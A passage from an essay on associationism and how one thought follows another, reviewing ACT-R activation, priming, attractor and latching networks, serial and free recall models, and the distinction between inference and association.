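The base level is higher if the person has used the item often or recently. Each of the other terms belongs to one of the cues she is attending to, where w is the cue's share of her attention and s is the strength of the link from the cue to the item. The shares add up to a fixed total, so a new cue takes attention away from the others. The strength is s = m − ln(n), where m is a constant and n is the number of items to which the cue is linked, so a cue linked to more items has a weaker link to each.

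Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 3 and the total attention is 1. Ann has links to eight items, including her birthday and her knee, so each link has a strength of 3 − ln 8, or 0.92. A wall calendar open at March has links to four items, including Ann's birthday and a dentist's appointment, so each link has a strength of 3 − ln 4, or 1.61. The base levels are 0.20 for the birthday, 0.50 for the knee and 0.40 for the appointment. When both cues are present, each gets half the attention.

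| Cues | Ann's birthday | Ann's knee | Dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 1.12 | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| Calendar alone | 1.81 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Ann and the calendar | 1.47 | 0.96 | 1.21 |

The most active item is Ann's knee when Ann is the only cue, and the dentist when the calendar is the only cue. The birthday is most active only when both cues are present. This is one possible answer to James's question of why thinking of Ann leads to one thought about her rather than another. The thought of Ann was not enough by itself to bring up the birthday, just as the word "ages" was not enough by itself to determine the next word of "Locksley Hall".

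ACT-R also includes random noise, so the most active item doesn't always win. If the chance of each item is proportional to e raised to twice its activation, the birthday comes up 33 per cent of the time with Ann alone, 39 per cent with the calendar alone and 51 per cent with both. If the thinker is already looking at the calendar, making her wonder about Ann raises the probability from 39 to 51 per cent. In this model, the wondering and the calendar are both causes of the thought about the birthday, and their effects depend on existing links and base levels.

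The equation also explains why an association can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose the thinker knows only two things about 12 March, including that it is Ann's birthday. The link from the date to this fact then has a strength of 3 − ln 2, or 2.31, while the link from Ann to it has a strength of 0.92. The date will therefore remind her of Ann more readily than Ann will remind her of the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* has a similar example, in which toucans bring green to mind faster than green brings toucans to mind, because so many other things are green.

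In an experiment published in 1974, Anderson found evidence that associates compete. People memorised sentences such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. People recognised a sentence in about 1.1 seconds when its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and in almost 1.4 seconds when each appeared in three.

The number of associates can't explain every asymmetry. "Salt" probably has about as many associates as "pepper", but "salt" seems to bring up "pepper" more readily than the reverse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider giving each link a separate strength in each direction, but they prefer to say that the link is symmetric and something else causes the difference. For example, people who know the phrase "ulterior motive" may recall the whole phrase more easily from "ulterior" than from "motive". Practice in recall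 may also matter, as Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962. In a typical experiment on word pairs, people see the first word and have to produce the second, so they get no practice in producing the first.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend symmetry by pointing out that people who learn a pair in one order usually acquire some association in the other direction too. But it is hard to see what would count against their view, since they can attribute any remaining asymmetry to a phrase or to practice. Even if they are right, wondering about Ann may strongly affect thoughts of her birthday but be little affected by them.

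The Scottish philosopher Thomas Brown thought such links explain nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an association is just the sequence of ideas, so it is circular to explain the sequence by a link. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar concession, that psychology can't explain why activating one node activates its neighbour and the explanation has to come from a lower level, such as neuroscience. Still, a link is more than a redescription of the sequence if psychologists can infer it from one kind of behaviour and use it to predict another.

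### Priming

Nineteenth-century psychologists timed associations. James reports that Wilhelm Wundt once got from "Sturm" (storm) to "Wind" in 0.341 seconds, and that James Cattell took an average of 0.340 seconds to get from a country to one of its cities. These figures show how quickly an associated word can come to mind, but not whether it would have come more slowly after a different word, which is what priming experiments measure.

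In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971), David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people two strings of letters at a time, one above the other, and asked them to decide whether both were words. People took 855 milliseconds on average for associated words such as "bread" and "butter", compared with 940 milliseconds for unrelated words such as "bread" and "doctor".

This is the kind of intervention that is hard to arrange for Ann. The experimenters chose which words to put together, so the difference can't be due to a reader already having food on her mind. But the experiment measured how fast people recognised a word in front of them. Nobody had to think of butter without seeing the word. The result therefore supports the claim that processing one word can make another more accessible, which is only part of what happens when someone wonders about Ann and the birthday comes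 to mind.

David Balota and Robert Lorch, in *Depth of Automatic Spreading Activation* (1986), tested whether activation spreads more than one step. They used pairs such as "lion" and "stripes", which are connected mainly through tigers. People began to pronounce "stripes" slightly sooner after reading "lion" than after an unrelated word. The gain was only a fraction of the 85 milliseconds in Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiment, as expected if each step weakens the connection. When people had to decide whether "stripes" was a word, "lion" gave them no reliable advantage. Balota and Lorch suspected that in this task people also check whether the two words go together, and "lion" and "stripes" don't appear to. In 1988 Timothy McNamara and Jeanette Altarriba did find a small effect in the decision task after removing the directly related pairs from the list.

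One natural explanation is spreading activation, in which "lion" activates "tiger", which activates "stripes". Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon proposed instead that no activation travels through a network. People compare both words together with their memories, and respond faster when the combination is familiar. "Lion" and "stripes" might be familiar enough together to speed the response by a few milliseconds. On either explanation, reading "lion" causes the faster response, but only spreading activation implies that "stripes" was already more active before the word appeared. The birthday would have to become more active in the same way if wondering about Ann were to bring it to mind.

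Priming also gives some support to Locke's claim that reason has little control over associations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite David Swinney's 1979 experiments, in which people heard sentences containing ambiguous words. Hearing "bug" made them quicker to recognise both words connected with insects and words connected with hidden microphones, even if the sentence was plainly about insects. A few syllables later, only the meaning that fitted the sentence still had an effect. The context ended the irrelevant association quickly but did not prevent it, which may be why the thinker can hear of a river bank without going on to think about money.

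Some priming depends on shared category rather than association, as when "cousin" primes "nephew". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a study in which patients with symptoms of Alzheimer's disease had lost this kind of priming but still showed priming between associated words. The study gives a reason for treating the two as separate mechanisms, so we can't tell from a faster response alone which one produced it.

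### Networks that settle and move on

Spreading activation can explain why an item becomes more accessible, but it explains less about how one whole memory replaces another. In a type of network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, a memory is a pattern of activity across many simple units, and each unit takes part in many memories. A unit is either on (+1) or off (−1). It repeatedly adds up its inputs from the other units and switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. When the network learns a pattern, the weight of the connection between two units increases if their values in that pattern match and decreases if they differ.

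A learned pattern is stable because the inputs to each unit push that unit towards the value it already has. If a cue sets only some of the units correctly, these push the others towards their values in the rest of the pattern. So a smell on a staircase could bring back the whole memory of a grandmother's kitchen. Physicists call such a stable state an attractor. But the network then stays in that state, so someone whose memory worked only like this could think of Ann but would never move on to anything else.

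Haim Sompolinsky and Ido Kanter, in *Temporal Association in Asymmetric Neural Networks* (1986), solved this problem by adding slower connections that run one way, from each pattern to its successor. Suppose the network is in the pattern for Ann, and the pattern for the birthday comes next. A unit that is on for Ann and off for the birthday gets an input of +1 from the fast connections, which keeps it on. At first the slow connections carry activity from the pattern before Ann, which also pushes the unit towards its value for Ann. After a delay they carry activity from the Ann pattern and give the unit an input of, say, −1.5. The total is then −0.5, so the unit switches off. Every other unit on which the two patterns differ flips in the same way, and the network moves to the birthday pattern.

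The delay gives each pattern time to settle before the push towards the next one begins. Without it, neighbouring patterns would tend to run together. The model is a clear case of chaining, since putting the network into the Ann pattern is enough to move it to the birthday pattern a little later. But every pattern needs a fixed successor. This suits a counting rhyme, though psychologists dispute whether people recall ordered lists this way. It suits ordinary musing less well, because Ann might lead to her birthday one day and her knee another.

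Alessandro Treves, in *Frontal Latching Networks* (2005), showed that a network can also move from one pattern to another without having learned any order. In his model, units become harder to keep active after they have been active for a while. The current pattern therefore weakens, and the network can move to another that partly overlaps with it, which Treves called "latching". This resembles James's account of the moon and the football, in which a shared part persists and is joined by new parts. Hobbes's acquaintance could have got from the king to Christ in the same way, if the patterns for the two betrayals had enough units in common.

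Eleonora Russo and colleagues, in *Free Association Transitions in Models of Cortical Latching Dynamics* (2008), simulated many such transitions and found that they depended on how similar the patterns were. The network moved more or less at random between patterns with little in common, and went back and forth between very similar ones. Moves between moderately similar patterns had more structure and depended on earlier states as well as the current one. These computer simulations show that fatigue and overlap can produce an orderly train of states, but not that human brains work this way.

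In a latching network, the pattern for Ann contributes to the next pattern in two ways. Its active units become fatigued, which ends it, and its overlap with other patterns affects which of them replaces it. Fatigue left over from earlier patterns also affects what comes next, so the same thought of Ann can lead to different thoughts on different occasions. Because the patterns share units, switching off the whole Ann pattern would also change part of the birthday pattern. This gives some support to the view that a train of thought has no fully separate links. Even so, a researcher can run the simulation from the Ann pattern and from another pattern, with the same leftover fatigue, and compare how often the birthday comes next.

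## Does each item in a sequence trigger the next?

Researchers can start a simulated network from any pattern, but they can't make a person wonder about Ann without affecting the rest of her mind. Experiments with lists partly avoid this problem because the psychologist chooses the sequence. If she reads out six letters and asks a listener to repeat them in order, K follows B because she put it there, not because of the listener's private concerns. She can also change one letter and see how that affects recall of the next.

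If people recall lists by chaining, each item brings back the next. Psychologists have tested this idea for more than half a century, and its simplest version has done badly.

### Lashley's objections

In the first half of the twentieth century, most American psychologists explained ordered behaviour as chains of reflexes. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) describes their view that each movement causes sensations, which trigger the next movement. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley attacked this view in a 1951 paper.

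One of Lashley's objections was speed. He put a musician's fastest finger strokes at sixteen a second, which leaves about 60 milliseconds for each. People need at least a tenth of a second to react to a touch, so the feel of one key can't trigger the next stroke. Terrace (2010) makes a similar point about singing in *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*, since people learn melodies rather than separate notes. Lashley added that movements can continue when the sensations from them are interrupted. But these arguments only count against chains that run through the senses. One thought could still trigger another inside the brain without any sensation in between.

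His argument from errors goes further. When a speaker swaps two words, the later one comes out early, so it must have been ready before its turn. A defender of chaining could reply that activation runs ahead along the chain, but would then have to explain what normally holds the later words back. Speakers usually swap a noun with a noun or a verb with a verb, which suggests that they had prepared a sentence frame with separate places for nouns and verbs. Sometimes only an ending moves. Rosenbaum and colleagues imagine a baseball announcer who means to say "two outs and one run" but says "two out and one runs". The announcer pronounces the misplaced ending like a "z", as "runs" requires, and not like the "s" of "outs". This suggests that the plural was planned before its sound was chosen.

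Lashley's best-known example is a sentence that begins "The mill-wright on my right thinks it right". The same sound occurs six times in the full sentence, as "wright", "right", "rite" and "write", and a different word follows it each time, so the sound alone can't determine the next word. This refutes a chain in which each sound alone triggers the next, but not one in which several earlier words act together, as James had already proposed for "Locksley Hall".

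### Lists that alternate similar and distinct letters

Letters whose names rhyme, such as B, V and T, are easy to confuse in memory. In 1968 the psychologist Alan Baddeley used this to test chaining by alternating rhyming letters with distinct ones, as in B K V R T M.

If each letter is the cue for the next, the distinct letters should be harder to recall than the rhyming ones. In a list that includes B, K, V, R in that order, V is the cue for R, but V sounds like B, so it should also tend to bring back K. V should be easier to recall because its cue is K, which sounds like nothing else in the list. But Baddeley found that people made their mistakes mostly on the rhyming letters and recalled the distinct letters about as well as in lists without any rhymes.

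*Unchained memory* (Henson, Norris and colleagues, 1996) repeated the test in three experiments. People read the letters silently in two of them and aloud in the other. Errors peaked at each rhyming letter, so a graph of errors against position had a sawtooth shape. The rhyming letters often had no effect on recall of the distinct ones, and they didn't change the kind of error that came next. Henson and colleagues concluded that chaining could not explain this kind of immediate recall.

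The conclusion depends on when the confusion happens. Suppose the person retrieves V correctly but slips while preparing to say it, and says "B". The V she retrieved could still cue R, so recall of R would not suffer. Osth and Hurlstone (2022), in *Do Item-Dependent Context Representations Underlie Serial Order in Cognition?*, simulated a model in which earlier items help to retrieve later ones, and found that it could produce the saw-toothed pattern if confusions arose at this late stage. The experiments therefore rule out chaining from the letter as spoken, but not every kind of dependence on earlier letters.

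Mistakes in order provide a different test. Suppose the list is A B C D, and someone recalls A and then jumps to C. If each item triggers the next, C should lead to D. Yet in 21 sets of results from published experiments, people more often went back to B than on to D. The exceptions came mainly from longer lists that people learned over several trials, and from tasks that allowed them to skip items. This result is harder to explain as a slip of the tongue, because a person who had retrieved B but said "C" would have no reason to say "B" next.

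### Recall by position

Many psychologists replaced the links between items with links from each item to its position. In a positional model, the person associates B with a marker for the beginning of the list, K with a slightly different marker, and so on. To recall the list, she runs through the markers again and recalls the letter associated with each. Neighbouring markers resemble each other, so people most often swap neighbouring letters.

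The series of markers is a common cause of B and K, and B does nothing to produce K. A railway timetable works the same way. The 9.10 train regularly leaves after the 9.00, but cancelling the 9.00 would not stop the 9.10 from leaving.

Two kinds of error support these models, because a chain from one item to the next would not explain them. First, a letter from the previous list sometimes intrudes, and it tends to appear in its old position. If the third letter of the last list was Q, Q is most likely to intrude in third place, even though the letters before it are now different. Second, when people hear a list in groups, they may swap items that have the same position in different groups. With 264 915, they may swap the 6 and the 1, which are three places apart but both in the middle of their groups.

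In 1997 Shengguang Chen, Karyl Swartz and Terrace published an experiment that more directly separated the effect of an item's position from the effect of its links to its neighbours. Rhesus monkeys learned to touch photographs on a screen in a fixed order. After they had mastered several lists of four, the experimenters made new lists by mixing photographs from different lists, so that no old neighbours stayed together. The monkeys still learned the new lists almost at once when every photograph kept its old position, so breaking the links between neighbours did little harm. When the positions changed, the monkeys took about as long as they did with unfamiliar photographs.

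Other models use neither positions nor chains. In the primacy model that Mike Page and Dennis Norris published in 1998, the first item of the list is the most active, the second a little less so, and so on. The person recalls the most active item first and then suppresses it, so the next most active can follow. B does affect K in this model, but it delays K rather than triggering it, because K can't be recalled until B is suppressed.

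### Recalling words in any order

In all these experiments, people were trying to reproduce an order. In free recall, which is a little closer to ordinary thinking, people study a list of words and then say the ones they remember in whatever order they come to mind.

Michael Kahana found in 1996 that the order of words in a list affects the order in which people recall them, even when they are free to recall them in any order. He measured the lag, or distance in the list, between each recalled word and the next. For each lag, he divided the number of times people made that jump by the number of times they could have made it. Suppose someone studies six words and recalls the fourth, then the fifth, then the second. She could have moved one place forward twice, from the fourth word to the fifth and from the fifth to the sixth. She did so once, so the probability is 0.5. She could have moved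 one place back only once, from the fourth word to the third, because by the time she recalled the fifth word she had already recalled the fourth. She didn't, so the probability is 0.

*A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context* (Howard and Kahana, 2001) shows results from several large experiments, some with lists of 20, 30 and 40 words. In all of them, short jumps were more likely than long ones, and a step to the next word was more likely than a step to the previous one. In studies of this kind, the forward step is often about twice as likely.

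The fact that people recall neighbouring words together doesn't show that each word triggers the next. The experimenter decided which words would be neighbours, but not which word the person recalled first. If people run through parts of the list in their minds, they will recall neighbouring words together without one triggering the other, just as A and B recurred together in the diary of the thinker with a background concern.

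In some experiments, the experimenter chooses the first item. Howard and Kahana cite work from the 1930s in which people learned a list of words in order, then heard single words from it and said what came to mind. They responded more often with words that had come after the one they heard than with words that had come before it. In 2005 Greg Schwartz and colleagues showed people a series of photographs and later tested whether they recognised them, in an order the experimenters chose. People recognised a photograph more readily if they had just seen one from a nearby place in the series, but only if they had recognised that one with high confidence. However, the experimenters didn't control confidence, and a spell of good attention during the original series could have made two neighbouring photographs easy to recognise. The word experiments don't have this problem, but they don't show whether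 a word brings its neighbour to mind directly or by bringing back the part of the list where both occurred.

Howard and Kahana argue for the indirect route. They had people do 16 seconds of demanding arithmetic between each word and the next, and people still tended to recall neighbouring words one after the other, more often forwards than backwards, much as they do without the arithmetic. If a link forms only when two words are in mind together, the arithmetic should have prevented most links. People might still have remembered the previous word when a new one appeared and linked the two then, but probably less often after 16 seconds of arithmetic, and the preference for neighbours did not measurably weaken.

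### A context that each item changes

Since the 1950s, some psychologists have explained memory by a mental context that drifts over time. It consists of whatever else is going on in a person's mind, such as her mood, her awareness of her surroundings and traces of recent thoughts. On this view, when she studies a list of words, she associates each word with the context at that moment, and the context at the time of the test serves as the cue for recall. She recalls the most recent words best because the context has changed least since she studied them.

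In the early models, the context drifted randomly regardless of what the person recalled, so it was a pure common cause. These models could not explain why recalling the twelfth word helps someone recall the thirteenth, because the context never returned to the middle of the list. Howard and Kahana first supposed that recalling a word restores the context to exactly what it was when the person studied that word. They dropped this idea, partly because someone who recalled an early word would then lose all sense of which words were recent.

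In their temporal context model, the context moves only part of the way back. The rule, in the form that later papers use, is

new context = ρ × old context + β × what the item brings back

where ρ and β are weights that keep the context at a constant overall size. The same rule applies while someone is studying the list and while she is recalling it. An item brings back two things: the context in which she studied it and the associations it had before the experiment. The studied context resembles the contexts of the words on both sides. The older associations favour the words that came afterwards. They entered the context when the word appeared, so they were still fading from it when the next words appeared, but they had not been there for the words before.

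In an example with invented numbers, a woman studies five words, ρ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. The match between the contexts of two words is multiplied by 0.6 for each step between them. She then does some arithmetic, which shifts the context by another three steps. A word brings back a mixture of three-quarters its studied context and one-quarter its older associations. If we leave out a small rescaling, the context then matches each word as follows:

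| Word in the list | Before any recall | After recalling word 2 | After recalling word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | already recalled | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.35 | already recalled |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The figure of 0.50 for word 3 is the sum of the rule's two parts. The old context contributes 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.048. The rest comes from word 2, whose studied context matches word 3 at 0.6. Word 2's older associations entered the context at 0.8 and had faded to 0.48 by word 3. Three-quarters of 0.6 plus one-quarter of 0.48 is 0.57, and 0.8 × 0.57 is 0.456.

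Before she recalls anything, word 5 has the best match. If she recalls word 2, the best match becomes word 3, and if the experimenter gives her word 4 instead, it becomes word 5 again. Intervening on the recalled word therefore changes which word is likely to come next, which would not happen if the context were only a common cause. But the word acts by changing the context, and the old context still affects the result. In the column for word 2, nearly half of the 0.29 for word 5 comes from the context that was there before she recalled word 2, which also helped to select word 2. So what comes next depends on both a shared cause and the previous item, as it did for the thinker whose wondering about Ann added a little to the influence of her background concern.

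Sederberg, Howard and Kahana (2008), in *A context-based theory of recency and contiguity in free recall*, combined the rule with a race in which the first word to gather enough support comes to mind. In their model, the drift of context explains why people recall recent words well, and the return of earlier contexts explains why they tend to recall neighbouring words together. Some evidence suggests that drift and return are separate processes. Kahana, Howard and Polyn (2008) report that normal ageing affects the tendency to recall neighbours together but not the advantage of recent words, as one would expect if older people's contexts drift as usual but return less fully.

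### The continuing defence of links between items

The same idea has since brought links between items back into the study of ordered lists. Gordon Logan's *Serial order in perception, memory, and action* (2021) compares three tasks that use the same materials: reporting a briefly displayed string of letters, recalling a string from memory, and copying it on a keyboard. Similar effects appeared in all three tasks, though their sizes differed, and Logan explained all three tasks by one process. While studying A B C, people store each letter with a context made of fading traces of the letters before it, so C is stored with a strong trace of B and a weaker one of A. Once they have recalled A and B, their current context has the same mix of traces. It matches the context stored with C better than any other, so they recall C. C then enters the context and helps them retrieve any letter that follows.

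Osth and Hurlstone object that a context made only of earlier items does not include position. When someone mistakenly recalls a letter from the previous list in its old position, the letters before it are new, so the contexts should not match. In their simulations, Logan's model could not fully explain these errors or the swaps between the middle items of different groups. They suggest adding positions to the model or finding some way to imitate them.

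Logan and Cox (2023), in *Serial Order Depends on Item-Dependent and Item-Independent Contexts*, accept that no reasonable change to the model will produce the swaps between groups. They propose that people sometimes use positions and sometimes earlier items. They also deny that the model is a chaining theory, since it finds the next item by comparing contexts rather than by following an association from one item to another. The mechanism is different, but that makes little difference to whether one item causes the next. If an experimenter could make a person retrieve X instead of B, her context would change, and so would her chance of retrieving C.

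*Serial memory* (2021) suggests that chains, positions and contexts may be different strategies for retrieving information from the same stored memories. Caplan, a memory researcher at the University of Alberta, likewise thinks there is enough evidence for and against both links and positions that the dispute between them is no longer useful. If these views are right, whether one item triggers the next may depend on what the person is trying to do, and a laboratory result about remembering six letters won't settle how one thought follows another on a walk.

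### From lists to undirected thought

The birthday has no fixed position in a list of thoughts about Ann, so positional models explain little about a wandering mind. The context model looks more promising, since thinking of Ann could bring back the circumstances of last year's party, and with them the birthday present. But its evidence comes from people trying to remember lists. The Psychonomic Society's *Context is everything—but what is context?* reports Douglas Hintzman's argument that learners rely on when things happened only if they have no better cue. A person thinking about a friend usually has plenty of better cues.

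One way to study undirected thought is to ask people to say whatever passes through their minds. This leaves the sequence more or less whole, unlike interrupting people to ask what they were just thinking. Gilles et al. (2025) found the two methods equally valid, though people's thoughts in the laboratory may differ from their thoughts in everyday life. Chandra Sripada and Aman Taxali's *Structure in the stream of consciousness* (2020) describes a pattern of clumps and jumps in speech recorded this way, in which people stay with a topic for several thoughts and then move abruptly to another only modestly related to the first. Independent raters largely agreed about where the jumps were, and automatic analysis of the text supported their judgments.

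If each thought simply called up a close associate, we would expect a more even drift from topic to topic. The clumps could come from each thought triggering the next within a topic, but also from a lasting concern that produces one thought about it after another. The jumps could come from something outside the train of thought, or from intermediate thoughts that the speaker had but didn't mention. The man in Hobbes's story who asked about the Roman penny would have counted as jumping, yet Hobbes could still suggest the thoughts that led to his question.

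The process that ends a thought may also differ from the one that determines the next thought. In *Dynamics of the Stream of Thought*, people let their minds wander, or said whatever words occurred to them, for two or three minutes at a time and pressed a key whenever their thoughts changed. The researchers modelled the timing of these changes using a quantity that builds up until it reaches a threshold. A model like this can predict when someone will stop thinking about Ann without predicting whether they will think about the birthday or lunch next.

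People's own concerns appear in their chains of associations even when an experimenter chooses the first word. In one study, 94 adults produced chains of associations from words they were given and also described six thoughts they often had in everyday life. The chains resembled the everyday thoughts in theme and emotional tone. The starting word may have led to the next few associations, but something more lasting seems to have influenced both the chains and the everyday thoughts.

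Sometimes a thought arrives with no apparent connection to what came before. Lia Kvavilashvili and George Mandler studied such cases in 2004, using diaries and questionnaires. A word, a picture or a tune would come into someone's head, typically during a routine activity, and often the person could find nothing in their thoughts or surroundings to explain it. Some of these items were related to things the person had come across hours or even days earlier. Kvavilashvili and Mandler suggested that the earlier encounter had made the item easier to activate. If so, the thought just before may have contributed little or nothing. But people can fail to notice a cue, as the thinker in the café failed to notice the song, so the diaries can't show how often thoughts come without one.

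Other involuntary memories come in chains. John Mace, who has collected these chains from people's diaries, reported in a 2014 review that the memories in a chain more often share a person or a theme than belong to the same period, such as one holiday. Free recall experiments, in which people tend to recall neighbouring words in a list together, would suggest the opposite. Mace's finding gives some support to Hintzman's doubt, although a word list gives people few themes to follow.

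Mace also came close to an intervention. In experiments published in 2005, he asked some people to recall events from a particular period of their lives. Over the following days, they recorded more involuntary memories from that period in their diaries than people who had not done the exercise. Since Mace decided who would recall the period, an existing preoccupation with it can't explain the difference. Deliberately remembering one's schooldays therefore does make other, involuntary memories of school more likely. But the exercise may have created a preoccupation that lasted for days. In that case, the preoccupation caused the later memories, and none of them need have triggered the next.

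## How does following by inference differ from following by association?

The woman who remembered Ann's birthday also had to infer from today's date, 10 March, that it was two days away. Models of recall can explain how the birthday came to mind, but not this inference, which she could make even if she had never thought "Ann's birthday is two days away" before.

Two people can reach the same thought in different ways, one by inference and the other by association. Nina and Clare support the same football club, and both wake up to the sound of rain. Each thinks "It is raining" and then "The game is cancelled". Nina believes that if it is raining, the game is cancelled, and she infers the second thought from this belief and the first thought. Logicians call her "if" belief a conditional, the part after "if" its antecedent, and her inference *modus ponens*. Clare has no such conditional in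 mind, but she has read so many cancellation notices on wet mornings that rain simply makes her think of cancelled games.

Nina's step is an inferential transition, which depends on how the contents or structures of her thoughts are related. Clare's is an associative transition, which rests on a learned link. Their conscious thoughts may be exactly alike, since Nina need not say the conditional to herself, but the two women should respond differently when something changes:

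| Change | Nina, who infers | Clare, who associates |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is clear, and she thinks "It is not raining" | Does not conclude that the game is cancelled | May still think of cancelled games |
| The club announces that its new pitch can take any amount of rain | Stops drawing the conclusion at once | Still thinks of cancelled games when it rains |
| For months, it rains only on days without a game | Draws the conclusion on the next wet match day | Thinks of cancelled games less readily |

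### Two ideas in a row are not a judgement

Someone can think of cancelled games without judging that today's game is cancelled. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make this point about sugar, writing concepts in capitals. If someone associates SUGAR with SWEET, she will tend to think of one after the other, but she can do that without thinking SUGAR IS SWEET. To think that, she has to apply sweetness to sugar, which philosophers call predication. The two ideas also occur together when someone denies that sugar is sweet.

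Links between concepts also cannot specify who did what to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey". Both thoughts contain the same three concepts, so the same links would join those concepts, yet the thoughts have very different effects on what a person thinks next.

An associationist can reply that links also join whole thoughts. If Clare has often thought "The game is cancelled" just after "It is raining", the second judgement may come to her complete. But the link only leads from one ready-made judgement to another, and something else must have formed each judgement. Such links also don't explain how someone reaches a new thought. In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) gives an example from physics. Suppose someone learns that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that a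 certain space-time is a Malament-Hogarth one. She can conclude that it has no Cauchy surface even if she hardly understands either term, and she can't have linked these thoughts through repetition.

The argument about sugar shows that an associative link is not a judgement, but it doesn't show that a system built from many such links could never make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work from 2023 in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained an artificial neural network, made of simple linked units like Hopfield's, to interpret new combinations of familiar elements much as people do.

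### Bare inferential transitions

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) define a basic kind of inference, the bare inferential transition, which need not be slow, deliberate or conscious. A move from thought A to thought B must meet three conditions to count as one.

First, A and B must have parts the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into "bananas", "are" and "often yellow", but not into "bana" and "nas a". A picture of a banana has no correct division, because any piece still shows part of the scene. Rotating a mental image to see whether two shapes match is therefore not an inference, however sophisticated the process is.

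Second, the structure of A and B must fit a rule built into the mind. One possible rule leads from "X is an [adjective] [noun]" to "X is a [noun]". It would take a thinker from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and it would apply equally to other adjectives and nouns. It would also lead from "This is a fake diamond" to "This is a diamond", so a built-in rule could be a bad one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that human mental logic may differ from anything in a textbook. They require only that the rule ignore all meanings except those of logical words such as "if" and "not". A mind might have a fixed routine leading from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". This would not be an association, and it would not be an inference either, because the routine depends on the meanings of nonlogical words such as "raining".

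A rule is built in if thoughts that fit its first half regularly produce thoughts that fit its second half, unless something interferes. The thinker doesn't have to know or represent the rule. Only things below the level of beliefs and desires, such as memory limits or brain injury, can interfere. So Nina can't avoid the conclusion just by wanting the game to go ahead.

Third, nothing else may be responsible for the move from A to B. If Nina's brother shouts up the stairs that the game is off before she has concluded anything, she has learned it from him.

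This definition excludes some steps that look like good inferences. One is the step from "Apples are red" to "Apples are coloured". Anything red is coloured, but the two thoughts have the same structure, and no sensible rule leads from "X is Y" to "X is Z". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that people who infer that apples are coloured also use the thought "If something is red, it is coloured". Anyone who doesn't use it, they say, is only associating, and conditioning should be able to weaken the link. This claim is testable, though it seems odd that someone who understands both words should need the extra premise.

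The definition may also predict too many thoughts. One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's possible rules leads from P and Q to "P and Q". Someone who thinks that it is raining and that she is hungry would combine the two, then combine the result with "It is raining", and so on without end. The definition allows for limits on memory and attention, which would stop her. But they also hold that a mind can have a rule and follow it in only a small percentage of actual cases. That makes it hard to show that a mind lacks the rule.

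### Inference without awareness

Some experiments suggest that people follow logical form without trying to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people conditionals such as "If there's a 3 then there's an 8" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then flashed the antecedent, 3, for 50 milliseconds between two masking images, so people did not consciously see it. This made people quicker to process the 8. Flashing the 8 did not make them quicker to process the 3, which fits logic, since the 3 doesn't follow from the 8.

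A symmetrical association between 3 and 8 should have worked in both directions. But people had just read the 3 before the 8, and associations often seem stronger in the direction people learned them, as with "salt" and "pepper". A conditional that mentions the 8 first, such as "There's an 8 if there's a 3", would separate inference from this one-way association.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss a 1959 experiment in which Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that people who had gone through an unpleasant initiation to join a group liked the group more than people who had not. If members had just associated the group with the unpleasantness, they should have liked it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that members reason unconsciously: "I am not stupid, but I would be if I had suffered this for a poor group, so the group must be good." They add that in later work the effect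 disappeared in people with lowered self-esteem, as it should if these people no longer believed the premise "I am not stupid". Lowering someone's self-esteem is close to intervening on a premise, though it probably changes much else about the person too.

### Can evidence change an association?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose three marks of an associative transition. One is that only conditioning can change the association, which is a modern form of Locke's claim that argument can't undo it. The conditioning can be extinction, in which one half of the pair keeps appearing without the other, or counterconditioning, in which something a person associates with a good feeling is repeatedly paired with a bad one, or the reverse.

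Association also differs from inference in ignoring logical form. "That is not a brown cow" activates whatever a person associates with brown and with cows, despite the "not". Associative transitions also do not preserve truth, since the thought of salt on the table leads to the thought of pepper even when there is no pepper there.

Extinction is an imperfect test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, associations sometimes return after they seem to have gone, and extinction may leave the old link intact and add a new one that competes with it. An inference can also turn into an association. If Nina reasons through the same steps every wet Saturday, she may eventually go straight from the thought of rain to the thought of the cancelled game, and it may still feel to her like reasoning.

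Social psychologists have tested the first mark on implicit attitudes, which are likes and dislikes that show up in indirect measures, such as how quickly a person sorts words or how she rates a neutral symbol just after seeing a face. Many psychologists have treated these attitudes as associations between a person or group and a good or bad feeling.

In 2015 Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson had people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it, and the readers formed negative implicit attitudes to him. When they learned that he had gone in to rescue people from a fire, their attitudes became positive at once, without many trials pairing him with pleasant things. New information reversed the attitude only when it led people to reinterpret what he had done earlier. It is hard to see how an association that only adds up good and bad experiences could respond to one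 fact in this way.

Jan De Houwer and others conclude that even standard conditioning teaches people propositions about what goes with what. In studies by Benedek Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, reading a single statement about a group changed implicit attitudes more than repeated pairings did. Defenders of association can reply that evidence acts on associations indirectly. Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed in 2006 that a person's new beliefs can activate new associations, which then affect the indirect measures. On this view, Mann and Ferguson's readers first reasoned that the man was a hero and then associated him with heroism.

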